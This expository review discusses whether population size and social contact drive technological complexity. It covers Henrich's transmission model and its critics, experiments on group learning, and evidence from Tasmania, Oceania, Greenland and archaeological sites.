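In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue that the human brain and long childhood evolved together with culture. Individual and social learning also seem to share many mental resources. Removing all culture would therefore not necessarily reveal a person's natural ability, because it would take away something that human development has come to depend on, much as it depends on food.

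Credit for what a person achieves is also hard to divide mathematically between ability and culture. Suppose that what a person can achieve equals $a \times c$, where $a$ is their ability to learn and reason and $c$ is the culture available to them. If either is zero, the person achieves nothing, so measuring each factor's contribution by removing it would give each of them all the credit. It still makes sense to ask how much a person gains from another year of school or a set of number words, because those questions compare people who all have some culture.

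## Why would more learners produce better technology?

Copying alone would cause a difficult skill to decline slowly, because most learners end up a little worse than the person they copy. According to the collective brain account, large populations make up for these losses more easily because they are more likely to include a learner who ends up better.

Henrich (2004) turned this idea into a formal model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He built it to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but it applies to any skill that people mostly learn from others.

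### Henrich's model

Suppose an apprentice can watch only one bowmaker, picked at random. On average that bowmaker has average skill, and the apprentice ends up somewhat worse, so skill declines. An apprentice who can pick the better of two bowmakers learns, on average, from someone with above-average skill, and one who can pick the best of a hundred learns from someone better still. Skill improves over time if choosing from more people raises it by more than imperfect copying lowers it.

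In the model, $N$ learners all identify the most skilled person of the previous generation and try to copy that person. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. $\beta$ measures how widely the results vary, and it is larger when learners interpret the skill in very different ways. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

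If the best person now has skill $z$, the next generation's results cluster around $z - \alpha$. The highest of $N$ results from a Gumbel distribution lies, on average, $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the most common one, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The change in the best skill from one generation to the next is therefore

$$\Delta z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

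As long as $N$ and $\beta$ stay the same, average skill stays a fixed distance below the best, so it changes by the same amount. Skill holds steady when the loss and the gain cancel out, which happens at a critical number of learners:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

For example, a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 8$ has a critical number of about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, skill rises by $0.87\beta$ per generation, and with 400 it falls by $1.43\beta$. Only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the demonstrator. Among 4,000 learners, at least one does so in roughly three generations out of four, but among 400, only in about one generation out of eight.

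| Difficulty of the skill ($\alpha/\beta$) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 400 learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | $+0.57\beta$ | $+2.87\beta$ |
| 7 | about 620 | $-0.43\beta$ | $+1.87\beta$ |
| 8 | about 1,670 | $-1.43\beta$ | $+0.87\beta$ |
| 9 | about 4,550 | $-2.43\beta$ | $-0.13\beta$ |

The table shows why a shrinking population would not lose all its skills at the same time. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 400, people would get worse at the skills with difficulty 7 and 8 but keep improving at the easiest one, though more slowly. A talented person might occasionally rediscover a lost technique, but with too few learners, people would gradually lose it again.

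$N$ counts the people who learn a particular skill and can learn it from one another. Henrich estimates that only 800 to 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians alive at European contact were learners of any one skill. This is because men and women learned different skills, and he leaves out children and, for the lower figure, older people. But a small group that often meets its neighbours may have an $N$ much larger than its own membership.

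### Teaching may matter more than numbers

The formula's three quantities correspond to the three influences on innovation that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe. A smaller $\alpha$ means higher transmission fidelity, a larger $\beta$ means more transmission variance, and a larger $N$ means more people to learn from.

Each doubling of the number of learners adds the same amount, $0.69\beta$ per generation, whether the number rises from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000, because the formula uses the logarithm of $N$. In the example with 400 learners, the population would have to quadruple to stop losing the skill. Better teaching that reduced $\alpha$ by 18% would have the same effect, as would a 22% increase in $\beta$. The model is famous for its claim about population size, but it also implies that a modest change in how people teach can matter as much as a very large change in population.

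Teaching could also change $\beta$. A strict master who corrects every departure from the usual method may reduce both the typical shortfall and the scatter. If both fell by half, the critical number of learners would stay the same, but the skill would improve or decline half as fast. Teaching helps most when it prevents common mistakes but still leaves people free to experiment.

Variance is useful in the model only because learners copy the best person and ignore everyone else, so bad results do no harm. In real life, a badly designed canoe can drown its maker. Variance is also much less useful when people can't tell which results are good.

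### Whom do people copy?

Henrich assumed that every learner can find and copy the most skilled person in a population. He argued that this assumption, though unrealistic, is cautious because it makes a loss of skill less likely. If a small population loses skills even when everyone copies the most skilled person, it should lose them faster when people choose less well.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepts this argument for losses but points out that it doesn't work for gains, because assuming that learners choose perfectly whom to copy makes it too easy for skills to improve. This matters because Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas had used a similar model in 2009 to attribute the spread of art, ornaments and more elaborate tools in the late Pleistocene to larger and denser populations instead of better brains. In their model, learners copy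 a parent and then have a chance to copy someone more skilled, with the most skilled people attracting the most learners.

Vaesen ran this model again with different rules for choosing the second demonstrator. When learners chose at random, population size made almost no difference except in very small populations. When they favoured people with the most common level of skill, population size made no difference. Even under Powell and his colleagues' rule, 1,000 learners could sustain skills that were hardly more difficult than those 250 could sustain.

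He also raises a problem for explanations of progress that assume no change in the mind. Earlier humans may have lacked the mental abilities needed to recognise the best demonstrator and wait for a chance to learn from that person. If so, population growth would have helped only after people had become good social learners, which is close to what the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts.

Henrich's model did better in Vaesen's tests. When Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve, which produces fewer exceptional results, population size still mattered, though slightly less.

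Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that neither model's assumptions match how people learn in small-scale societies. Several field studies suggest that children there learn mainly from their parents. Hunters may also learn from uncles, siblings or people outside the family, but the studies rarely show them seeking out the most skilled person. In simulations where everyone copied only a same-sex parent, population size had no effect on skill.

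This also weakens Henrich's claim that his assumption is cautious. Skills could decline if learners chose poor demonstrators. But if people copy only their parents, or choose at random, the average loss is the same in a large population as in a small one, so a fall in population would not explain the decline.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later that year that only some people need to copy the best. Henrich's original paper had already included a version in which learners copy the most skilled person a proportion $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise:

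$$\Delta z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Here, copying parents slows any change in skill but doesn't alter the critical number of learners. The simulations in which everyone copies a parent are an extreme case, $p = 0$. Henrich and colleagues argue that real people usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful, particularly where skill varies a lot. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

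Their reply is mostly convincing, but the equation understates the skill lost when children copy their parents. Skill doesn't change when $p$ is zero, so the equation assumes that copying a parent involves no average loss. It is hard to see why children would copy an expert badly but a parent perfectly. If both kinds of copying are equally inaccurate, only the learners who copy the best person would reliably raise skill, and the critical number could rise to as much as $N^*/p$. In the earlier example, it would rise from 1,670 to about 3,350 if half of the learners copied their parents, and to about 6,700 if three quarters did. Population size would still matter, but a society would need more people to keep a difficult skill.

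Field studies disagree about how much people learn from their parents. Henrich cites work in which parents account for 70 to 80% of the transmission of craft skills, and other work in which they explain only about 5% of the differences among adults. The proportion probably also depends on the skill, because it's much easier to see who brings home the most fish than whose food is slowly poisoning the family.

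Following the majority can also help. Henrich and colleagues describe a young hunter who picks the three best hunters in the community and copies whatever most of them do. The young hunter benefits from their success while avoiding some of their individual mistakes. In laboratory studies they cite, people mostly copied successful individuals when some options were clearly better, and followed the majority more often when the aim was to coordinate with others. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) reports a simulation in which the effect of population size depends on how transparent the available information is and how strongly people favour popular choices.

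### When one change affects everything else

Henrich's formula measures difficulty by how badly people copy a skill. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead define complexity by how strongly the parts of a technique depend on one another. To strike a flake from a stone, for example, a toolmaker prepares the surface, positions the stone, grips the hammerstone and hits the stone with it. A better grip may be useless unless the toolmaker also positions the stone differently.

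In their simulation, a technique is a string of up to 50 elements, each in one of two states. The value of each element depends on its own state and on the states of a certain number of others. Populations of 10 and 500 people copied these techniques for 100 generations.

When the elements of a technique were fairly independent, larger populations did better. As the elements became more interdependent, that advantage disappeared, and in some of the most intricate cases 10,000 people did no better than 10. If people copy each element correctly 99% of the time, about 40% of copies of a 50-element technique contain at least one mistake. When that mistake changes the value of dozens of other elements, it can ruin an excellent design. Good demonstrators also became harder to recognise, because they were only slightly better than everyone else.

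These results came from learners who were more likely to copy better demonstrators but often copied mediocre ones. When everyone copied the best person instead, the larger populations mostly kept their advantage, except when copying was very inaccurate.

Henrich and colleagues object that people could never have developed the simulation's most intricate techniques, because nobody can gradually improve a design if nearly every small change disrupts it. They also point out that the simulation leaves out hierarchy, although Herbert Simon, whose definition of complexity it borrows, regarded hierarchy as central. Many real tools have parts that people can improve fairly separately. A bowmaker can try a new string without redesigning the arrows, though changing the wood may require a different shape. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the problem for most tools, but it gives good reason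 to doubt that every kind of complexity grows with population.

### Why progress might slow down

Another weakness of Henrich's formula is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change as people become more skilled. A population above the critical number would therefore keep improving forever at the same rate. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, adds that the model puts no limit on what one learner can achieve, so a huge leap is always possible, though very unlikely. That possibility fits badly with the claim that human technology is beyond what any individual could invent.

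It seems more realistic to assume that better techniques are harder to learn. In his 2011 paper on acquiring culture, Alex Mesoudi modeled learning as taking more time as knowledge accumulated. Each generation spent more of its time learning what earlier generations already knew, until no time was left to add anything and knowledge stopped growing. Henrich and colleagues note that larger populations in his simulations still reached greater complexity when people copied effective techniques or successful individuals.

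A similar change to Henrich's formula would also produce a ceiling. If $\alpha$ rises as a skill improves, progress stops when $\alpha/\beta$ reaches $0.577 + \ln N$, which is about 6.6 for 400 learners and about 8.9 for 4,000. A larger population would then reach more advanced skills but would not keep improving indefinitely. This is more plausible than endless growth, and it suggests that inventions that make learning easier, such as writing or better teaching methods, could raise the ceiling without population growth.

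The formula also describes only how well people perform a skill, not whether they give it up. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of its members. The survivors are less skilled and catch only 90. They might switch to a simpler method, but with fewer people to feed, they might also keep using nets. They could also trade for food or spend more time practising. A decline in skill therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a simpler set of tools.

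Small populations are also more likely to lose skills by chance. If only two people in a village know how to make barbed spears, one accident could end the practice. Henrich and colleagues cite a model in which larger populations keep more skills even when everyone copies a parent or chooses at random. Larger populations could therefore have more kinds of tools even if Vaesen is right about how people copy. But Henrich doubts that chance alone could explain a long decline, because people could reinvent useful things and chance wouldn't single out the most complex tools.

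Together, the models suggest that population size matters most when a skill is hard to copy, people can recognise better versions of it, and they can improve one part without spoiling the rest. It matters least when people copy only their parents or follow the majority regardless of results.

### What happened in laboratory groups

Most laboratory tests of the idea use chains of learners, as the wheel experiments did. For *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex and three colleagues instead had members of the same group learn from one another in a computer game. They divided 366 players into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to make their own over many rounds. Between rounds they could see the scores of the others in their group and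 study one person's design.

Larger groups forgot less of what they had seen, improved the designs more often, and were more likely to keep making both objects. These results match Henrich's model well, including the loss of complicated skills in small groups.

If the formula is right, results from only 16 players can still be relevant to whole societies. Going from 2 learners to 16 should have as large an effect as going from 500 to 4,000, because both are eightfold increases. The more serious limitation is that small groups can sustain only fairly easy skills. With 16 learners, a skill improves only if $\alpha/\beta$ is below about 3.3, which makes it much easier than anything in the table above.

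In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues varied the number of people each participant could learn from. In one experiment, people with no training tried to recreate a complicated picture using image-editing software, then passed on what they had learned. Performance improved steadily over ten generations when participants could learn from five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one.

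Their other experiment began with people trained to tie a set of knots expertly. Skill declined as untrained people learned from them and from one another, but it declined faster when each learner had one demonstrator instead of five. The two experiments therefore show both processes the theory describes, gaining a skill and losing one.

Marius Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar pattern with jigsaws in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014). They arranged 80 people in ten chains. In some chains, each person saw one partly finished puzzle from the previous generation, and in others each person saw three. The average number of pieces in place rose over the generations only in the chains where people saw three.

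Learning from several people can also protect against forgetting. In *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had people receive a story either twice from the same person or once from each of two people. The stories survived better when they came from two people. If one person leaves out a detail, the other may still include it. Henrich's formula doesn't cover this benefit, because each learner in it copies only one person.

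### Why paper planes gave a different result

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had already found no benefit from extra demonstrators in *Human cumulative culture in the laboratory* (2010). Their participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or three planes from earlier participants. Seeing more planes did not make the new ones fly further. However, everyone had the same total time to look, so people who saw three planes had less time to study each one.

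Fay, De Kleine and colleagues fixed this problem in a much larger experiment (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019). They gave 543 students in Australia the same time per plane and compared chains in which each student saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Another group worked alone, each making eight planes in a row.

The larger groups produced more varied planes, and the best plane in their first generation flew further. But over eight generations, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres with one demonstrator. It changed by 0.22 metres with two and −0.23 metres with four, and both changes were too small to be clear evidence of a trend. Students working alone improved by 1.38 metres, although they had much more practice than anyone else.

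Fay and colleagues think that seeing several planes overloaded people's working memory, because a learner had to remember what each plane looked like, how to fold it and how far it had flown. Students in every condition were more likely to copy planes that flew well, but the new planes resembled the old ones less when there were more demonstrators. Some of this drop in resemblance may be automatic, since a student who closely copies one of four planes will usually make something less like the other three. The larger groups also made more folds, which could have made their planes harder to copy.

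In the experiments with computer tasks and knots, people could avoid much of this load. Players in the arrowhead experiment saw the scores and chose one design to study. Learners with five demonstrators also knew how well each had done, and in the knot experiment they overwhelmingly chose to watch only one. The paper-plane students had to look at every plane, good or bad. Together, these experiments show that more demonstrators help when people can easily find the best one, but can distract learners who have to look at them all.

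This difference matters because critics of Henrich's model think people can't always identify the best demonstrator. An experimenter who displays accurate scores removes that difficulty. In everyday life, people have to judge skill from evidence such as a hunter's catch, which depends partly on luck, though they also have years to watch and can ask questions.

The difficulty of the task probably matters too. If learners usually do worse than their demonstrator, a chain with only one person per generation should get worse over time. The one-demonstrator planes improved, so the average student must have made a better plane than the one they saw. People can therefore largely work out for themselves how to fold a good paper plane. Henrich didn't intend his model for such tasks, because he expects people to have made the easy improvements to most real crafts long ago. Knot-tying fits his model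 better, since people who learned knots from others gradually lost the skill.

But the ease of the task can't fully explain the result. If extra demonstrators were merely unnecessary, the larger groups would have improved as much as the smaller ones. Something about seeing several planes must have held them back. Memory load is a reasonable explanation, though Fay and colleagues tested it only indirectly. A direct test would let some students choose which planes to study, or leave all the planes in front of them while they worked.

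Someone who sees three partly finished jigsaws can combine a corner from one with an edge from another, and can easily tell whether a piece fits. Paper planes are more like competing designs, and half of one may not work with half of another. More demonstrators seem to help when learners can combine their solutions or ignore the worse ones.

In all these experiments, people learned a new task in a short session, with little time to practise or get to know their demonstrators. An apprentice can learn from one person for years before visiting another, which gives memory time to recover. Large populations may therefore be more useful outside the laboratory than the paper plane results suggest. But real crafts also take much longer to learn, so few people can study with five masters.

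## Do real toolkits grow with population and contact?

Laboratory groups work together for an hour or two, so to find out whether societies keep or lose their tools over centuries, researchers have to compare real ones. The argument started with Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In 1971 the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the Tasmanians' culture then slowly declined until Europeans arrived. Henrich used a formal model to attribute that decline to isolation, which left the Tasmanians with too few people to learn from.

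### What did the Tasmanians lose?

Henrich pointed out that Tasmanians in colonial times had only about two dozen kinds of tool. Mainlanders across the strait had nearly all of these and many more, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. But Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, because mainlanders may have invented or adopted them after rising seas cut Tasmania off. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the only artefacts we know Tasmanians stopped making are bone points, which disappear from the record about 4,000 years ago.

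Bone points were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shells. Henrich's formula predicts that a smaller pool of learners should lose its hardest skills first, so bone points should have outlasted these. The timing also fits the formula poorly, because people gave up the points some 6,000 years or more after the island became isolated.

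One possible reply is that the bone points were part of a harder technique. Henrich and colleagues argue that the parts of a technology often depend on one another, so people who forget how to make bowstrings soon have no use for what they know about arrows. If Tasmanians used bone points to pierce skins for fitted clothing, they may have lost more than a simple tool. But skin clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to find, and people may have needed less of it as the climate warmed. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

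The colonial records are also a poor guide to how simple Tasmanian technology was. One of the main sources is the diaries of George Augustus Robinson, who travelled the island from 1829, after years of killing and disease, to persuade the survivors to leave their land. In 2002 the botanist Beth Gott used historical accounts of how Tasmanians made fire to challenge some colonists' claim that they couldn't. The short list of tools may therefore partly reflect what Europeans noticed. It also leaves out most of what people knew. Vaesen and colleagues mention ochre mining, funeral rites and a rich store of songs, dances and stories, many of them harder to learn than making a bone point. Tasmanian Aboriginal women still make shell necklaces, a craft families have handed down through the colonial period.

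Tasmania is weak evidence that population size affects toolkits. Neither side in the present dispute attributes the Tasmanians' short list of tools to inferior minds, as nineteenth-century Europeans did, and Henrich's explanation assumes that Tasmanians were as capable as anyone else.

### Ten island societies

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on more societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the marine foraging tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this test because the sea separates populations more clearly than most boundaries on land, and because islanders face fairly similar problems in getting food from the sea.

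According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, the data include each society's historical population, whether its contact with other islands was low or high, its number of tools, and the average number of distinct parts per tool, which is the measure of complexity. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as 16.

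| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
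| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

The larger societies tend to have more kinds of tool. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 65% of the variation in the number of kinds, and a society with ten times as many people has on average about 1.9 times as many. The average number of parts per tool also rises with population, though less regularly.

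The sample has only ten societies, and one of them, Hawaii, had almost 16 times as many people as Tonga, the next largest. Even without Hawaii, population accounts for about half of the variation in kinds of tool, and the slope is slightly steeper, but the link with parts per tool is too weak to be clear. If we also leave out Malekula, the smallest society, both links still run in the predicted direction, but neither is clear.

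The evidence on contact is even thinner. Four of the five high-contact societies had more kinds of tool than expected for their population, compared with only one of the five low-contact societies. Chuuk, for example, had fewer people than Manus but more contact, and had 40 kinds of tool to Manus's 28. This fits the collective brain account, but the tools on Manus had far more parts, and across the ten societies more contact did not go with more parts per tool.

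A rating of low or high contact also doesn't record whom people met or what they learned. Stone tools can give more detail, because their chemistry often identifies where the stone came from. *Artifact geochemistry demonstrates long-distance voyaging in the Polynesian Outliers* (2023) used this method on finds from small islands west of the main Polynesian region. Applying the method to all ten societies could replace the two categories with a map of contacts, although people can carry stone between islands without teaching anyone anything.

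Henrich and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Adrian Bell followed women in Tonga who were trying to learn an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skill varied roughly as Henrich's formula assumes, with a long tail of unusually good weavers. When Bell estimated the formula's two quantities from their work, he found that the skill could easily decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and the weavers began to reconstruct it from an old, tattered piece in a museum. The loss shows that such skills can disappear, but the disruption that came with Europeans could explain it just as well as a shortage of learners could.

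### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, looked for the same pattern among 40 farming and herding groups from five regions. They counted every tool people used to produce, process or store food. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. Rainfall and temperature accounted for almost no additional variation.

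This sample is larger and more varied than the Pacific one, but it can't show whether the population or the toolkit grew first. Ploughs, irrigation and granaries let more people live on the same land, so a better toolkit may have produced the larger population. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies usually have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master techniques that would take too long for someone who also has to farm, even if few other people know them. Specialisation could therefore link population with complex tools without the mechanism in Henrich's model, and neither this study nor Kline and Boyd's controlled for it. Henrich and colleagues reply that people specialise because accumulated know-how becomes too much for one person to learn. If so, treating specialisation as a separate cause would hide part of population's effect on tools.

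Studies of hunter-gatherers have found a different result. Mark Collard's team compared 20 groups from around the world and found no effect of population. Toolkits varied with temperature and plant growth, which the team used as rough measures of the risk that food would run out. *Risk, mobility or population size* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) later tested the three explanations in its title on hunter-gatherers of western North America. The results again favoured risk, according to *Tool use as adaptation*.

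According to the risk explanation, specialised tools, which tend to be more elaborate, make a hunt less likely to fail. A family that can gather other food tomorrow can manage with a simple spear, but one that will starve without a seal needs a harpoon whose head stays in the animal. Mobility could work against elaborate toolkits, because people who often move camp have to carry what they own.

Collard and colleagues suggest three reasons why population might matter for food producers but not for hunter-gatherers. One is that hunter-gatherers depend more directly on what the environment provides. They may also have stronger customs of sharing information, so a small group loses less know-how. Finally, population may have no effect until it exceeds about 12,000, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in their sample. The Pacific data don't fit the last suggestion well, since seven of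 the ten societies were smaller than that and the trend remains when Hawaii is excluded.

### Who counts as the population?

In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the eight studies they found that had tested population alongside at least one other possible cause, such as risk or mobility. Two of these, Kline and Boyd's study and the study of food producers, supported an effect of population. Four others found that toolkits varied only with risk, one found that they varied with both risk and mobility, and one supported an explanation based on a change in ecological and demographic conditions. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that the link between population and toolkits was at best inconsistent.

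Henrich and eight co-authors objected to the count. They said that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. If they are right, the count is closer to two positive studies and three negative ones. They also listed findings that Vaesen and colleagues had left out, including a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. But vocabulary is only loosely comparable with tools, since a word is useful only if other people know it.

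Their main objection was that the hunter-gatherer studies had counted the wrong people. The $N$ in Henrich's formula covers everyone who can learn from one another, including people in neighbouring groups. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa shared a currency of shells that came mostly from what is now British Columbia. The North American study nevertheless treated them as three separate populations, and it also separated nine Shoshone groups, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tool in American cities and expecting small towns to lack modern ones.

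The population figures were also doubtful. Nearly all the negative studies took them from a 2001 compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared his figures for 15 Californian groups with an older review of census evidence, and only one matched. Binford gave 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, where the older review gave 3,900. For 11 of the 15 groups, the two figures differ by a factor of 2.3 or less, which matters little on a logarithmic scale. But for Binford's three smallest groups, the older review gave roughly 4, 11 and 41 times as many people. Such errors could hide a real difference between small and large groups.

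Collard and his colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Their study of food producers also used ethnographers' population estimates, with no allowance for contact, and found that population had a strong effect. They argued that missing information about contact therefore couldn't explain the negative results. Henrich and colleagues replied that the two samples are very different. Many of the farming groups were whole peoples with their own language, territory and marriage customs, such as the Mapuche of Chile, and several lived on islands. The farming groups ranged from a few thousand people to tens of millions. A census of such a group comes much closer to counting the people who learn from one another than a census of a band of a few hundred, whose members also learn from relatives in nearby bands.

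I find this reply convincing as a criticism of the hunter-gatherer studies. It gives the theory itself less support, because flaws in a test don't show that a better test would have favoured the theory. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a supporter can explain any small group with a rich toolkit by saying it must have had contacts. In a short rejoinder, *The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*, Vaesen and colleagues kept to their conclusion. Outside the dispute, *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) still treats risk as a better predictor of hunter-gatherers' toolkits than population density.

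### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit case avoids some of these problems because it follows one group over time. The Polar Inuit, now usually called Inughuit, lived in the far north-west of Greenland and had little or no contact with other Inuit for much of the early nineteenth century. Boyd and colleagues say that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable people. The survivors couldn't make kayaks, bows or pronged fishing spears. Without these tools they had trouble hunting caribou and catching fish, and their numbers fell. In the 1860s, migrants from the Baffin Island region, led by a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq, reached them and taught them to make all three again.

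A change in ability or environment can't easily explain the recovery, because the same people in the same place took up the tools once somebody could show them how. Their decades without kayaks also suggest that kayaks are hard to reinvent, even for people who hunt on sea ice and know of them from older relatives.

The cause of the loss is less certain. The British explorer John Ross reported that the Polar Inuit had no boats when he met them in 1818, so they may have stopped making kayaks before the epidemic. Colder conditions had left the sea frozen for more of the year, and wood was scarce, so kayaks would have been less useful and harder to build. If the epidemic did destroy the knowledge, it did so by killing the few people who had it. That can happen in any small group, however well its members copy, whereas Henrich's formula describes a gradual decline.

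The anthropologist Dwight Read uses the same people as evidence against the theory. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, he points out that the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik of east Greenland each had complex tools although only a few hundred people in each group could learn from one another. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt counted a total of 202 parts in the Angmaksalik's food-getting tools, but 15 in those of the Tasmanians, who were roughly ten times as numerous. Read found that hunter-gatherers' tools varied with a combination of risk and the number of times people moved each year, but not with the number of people who could learn from one another.

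These examples show that a few hundred people can sustain complex technology, but not that they could have developed it. Both groups descended from the Thule, who had spread across the Arctic from Alaska within the previous thousand years and brought kayaks and harpoons with them. In Henrich's formula, a group somewhat too small to maintain a skill loses it only slowly, so a few centuries of isolation might do little damage. The Greenland toolkits are therefore evidence that risk and inheritance matter a great deal, but only weak evidence against an effect of population size.

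### Evidence from older sites

Archaeology covers much longer periods, but researchers have to estimate the populations as well as the tools. Powell and his colleagues attributed the spread of art and elaborate tools to denser populations, and inferred those densities from genetic data. But Vaesen and colleagues point out that, according to newer genetic estimates, the change in Africa came between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when populations were shrinking, and the change in Europe came when its population was unusually low. The estimates may change again, so neither set is strong evidence.

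*Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* (2021) treats an innovation like an infectious disease, which dies out unless each carrier passes it to enough others. In this model, rock art can become established only where population density exceeds a threshold. When the researchers compared a global set of rock art sites with estimates of ancient population density, the threshold model fitted better than one in which the amount of art rises in proportion to population. But the study again used density as a proxy for contact, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this link is relatively weak. People in a sparse population might meet as many others as people in a dense one if they travel more widely.

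At Shuidonggou in northern China, people who had made stone blades went back to much simpler flakes and cores around 34,000 years ago. *After the blades* (2022) suggests that a shrinking, fragmented population may have lost the technique. It also suggests that people may have changed how they moved between camps, since those who live beside a good source of stone have little reason to make elaborate tools that last. Both explanations predict much the same flakes, so we can't tell them apart from the stones alone.

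The unbroken record of Oldowan flakes that Key and colleagues described in 2025 doesn't count against the formula, because very few learners can sustain a skill that is easy to copy or reinvent. Key warned in 2026 that a practice may have lasted longer than its surviving remains suggest, so apparent losses can also mislead.

### What data could separate the explanations?

The most useful evidence would be a measure of contact that doesn't depend on how many tools each group has. Collard's team looked for signs of contact by testing whether groups that lived close together had similar numbers of tools. Henrich and colleagues object that two groups can each have 20 tools and share none. They suggest comparing the percentage of tools in common, and cite work by Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan, which found that neighbouring Californian groups had much more similar technology, even after allowing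 for ecology. Researchers could use such comparisons, together with traded stone and shell, to work out which groups formed one network and then count the people in it.

The collective brain account predicts that larger networks will have richer toolkits than smaller ones facing the same risk of hunger. The risk explanation predicts that, within a single network, people with more reliable food will have simpler tools. Henrich and colleagues say both could be true. Timing would also help separate cause from effect. If population size drives toolkits, tools should become simpler after a population shrinks or loses contact. If better tools mainly feed more people, new tools should appear before the population grows.

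Cecilia Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues made a start on measuring contact in *Cultural evolution of Central African hunter-gatherers reflects a deep history of interconnectivity* (2024). They compared the musical instruments, foraging tools and vocabulary of hunter-gatherers across the Congo Basin with genetic evidence of past contact. The distribution of instruments matched very old genetic links between the groups, and distant groups shared many musical terms. But people seem to have exchanged foraging tools less often, perhaps because each group needed tools that suited its own surroundings. This supports the claim that hunter-gatherers belonged to large networks. It also suggests that food-getting tools, which nearly all of these studies rely on, may be the part of culture that such networks affect least.

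## Are inventions mostly recombinations, and which networks produce them?

In Henrich's formula, contact with more people helps because some of them are worth copying. Contact can also lead to recombination, which Muthukrishna and Henrich count as a source of innovation alongside luck and incremental improvement.

Muthukrishna and Henrich's examples of luck include Charles Goodyear, who found a way to toughen rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, and Percy Spencer, who noticed that radar microwaves had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, which led to the microwave oven. The light bulb illustrates incremental improvement, because at least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced versions that sold. For recombination, they cite family trees of bicycles and portable radios, in which later designs combine parts from different earlier ones.

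A single invention can come from all three sources. Goodyear already knew about the problems with rubber from his contact with a company that made it, so he could recognise the accident's value. Muthukrishna and Henrich know of no systematic comparison of the three sources and acknowledge that they rely on case studies. Accidents, like expeditions, become famous partly because they make good stories, so a list of famous ones can't show how often luck matters.

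### How ideas multiply

The case for recombination starts with the fact that possible combinations grow faster than the number of ideas. A society with $n$ ideas has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 100 ideas make 4,950. If people combine three ideas at a time, 10 ideas make 120 combinations and 100 ideas make 161,700.

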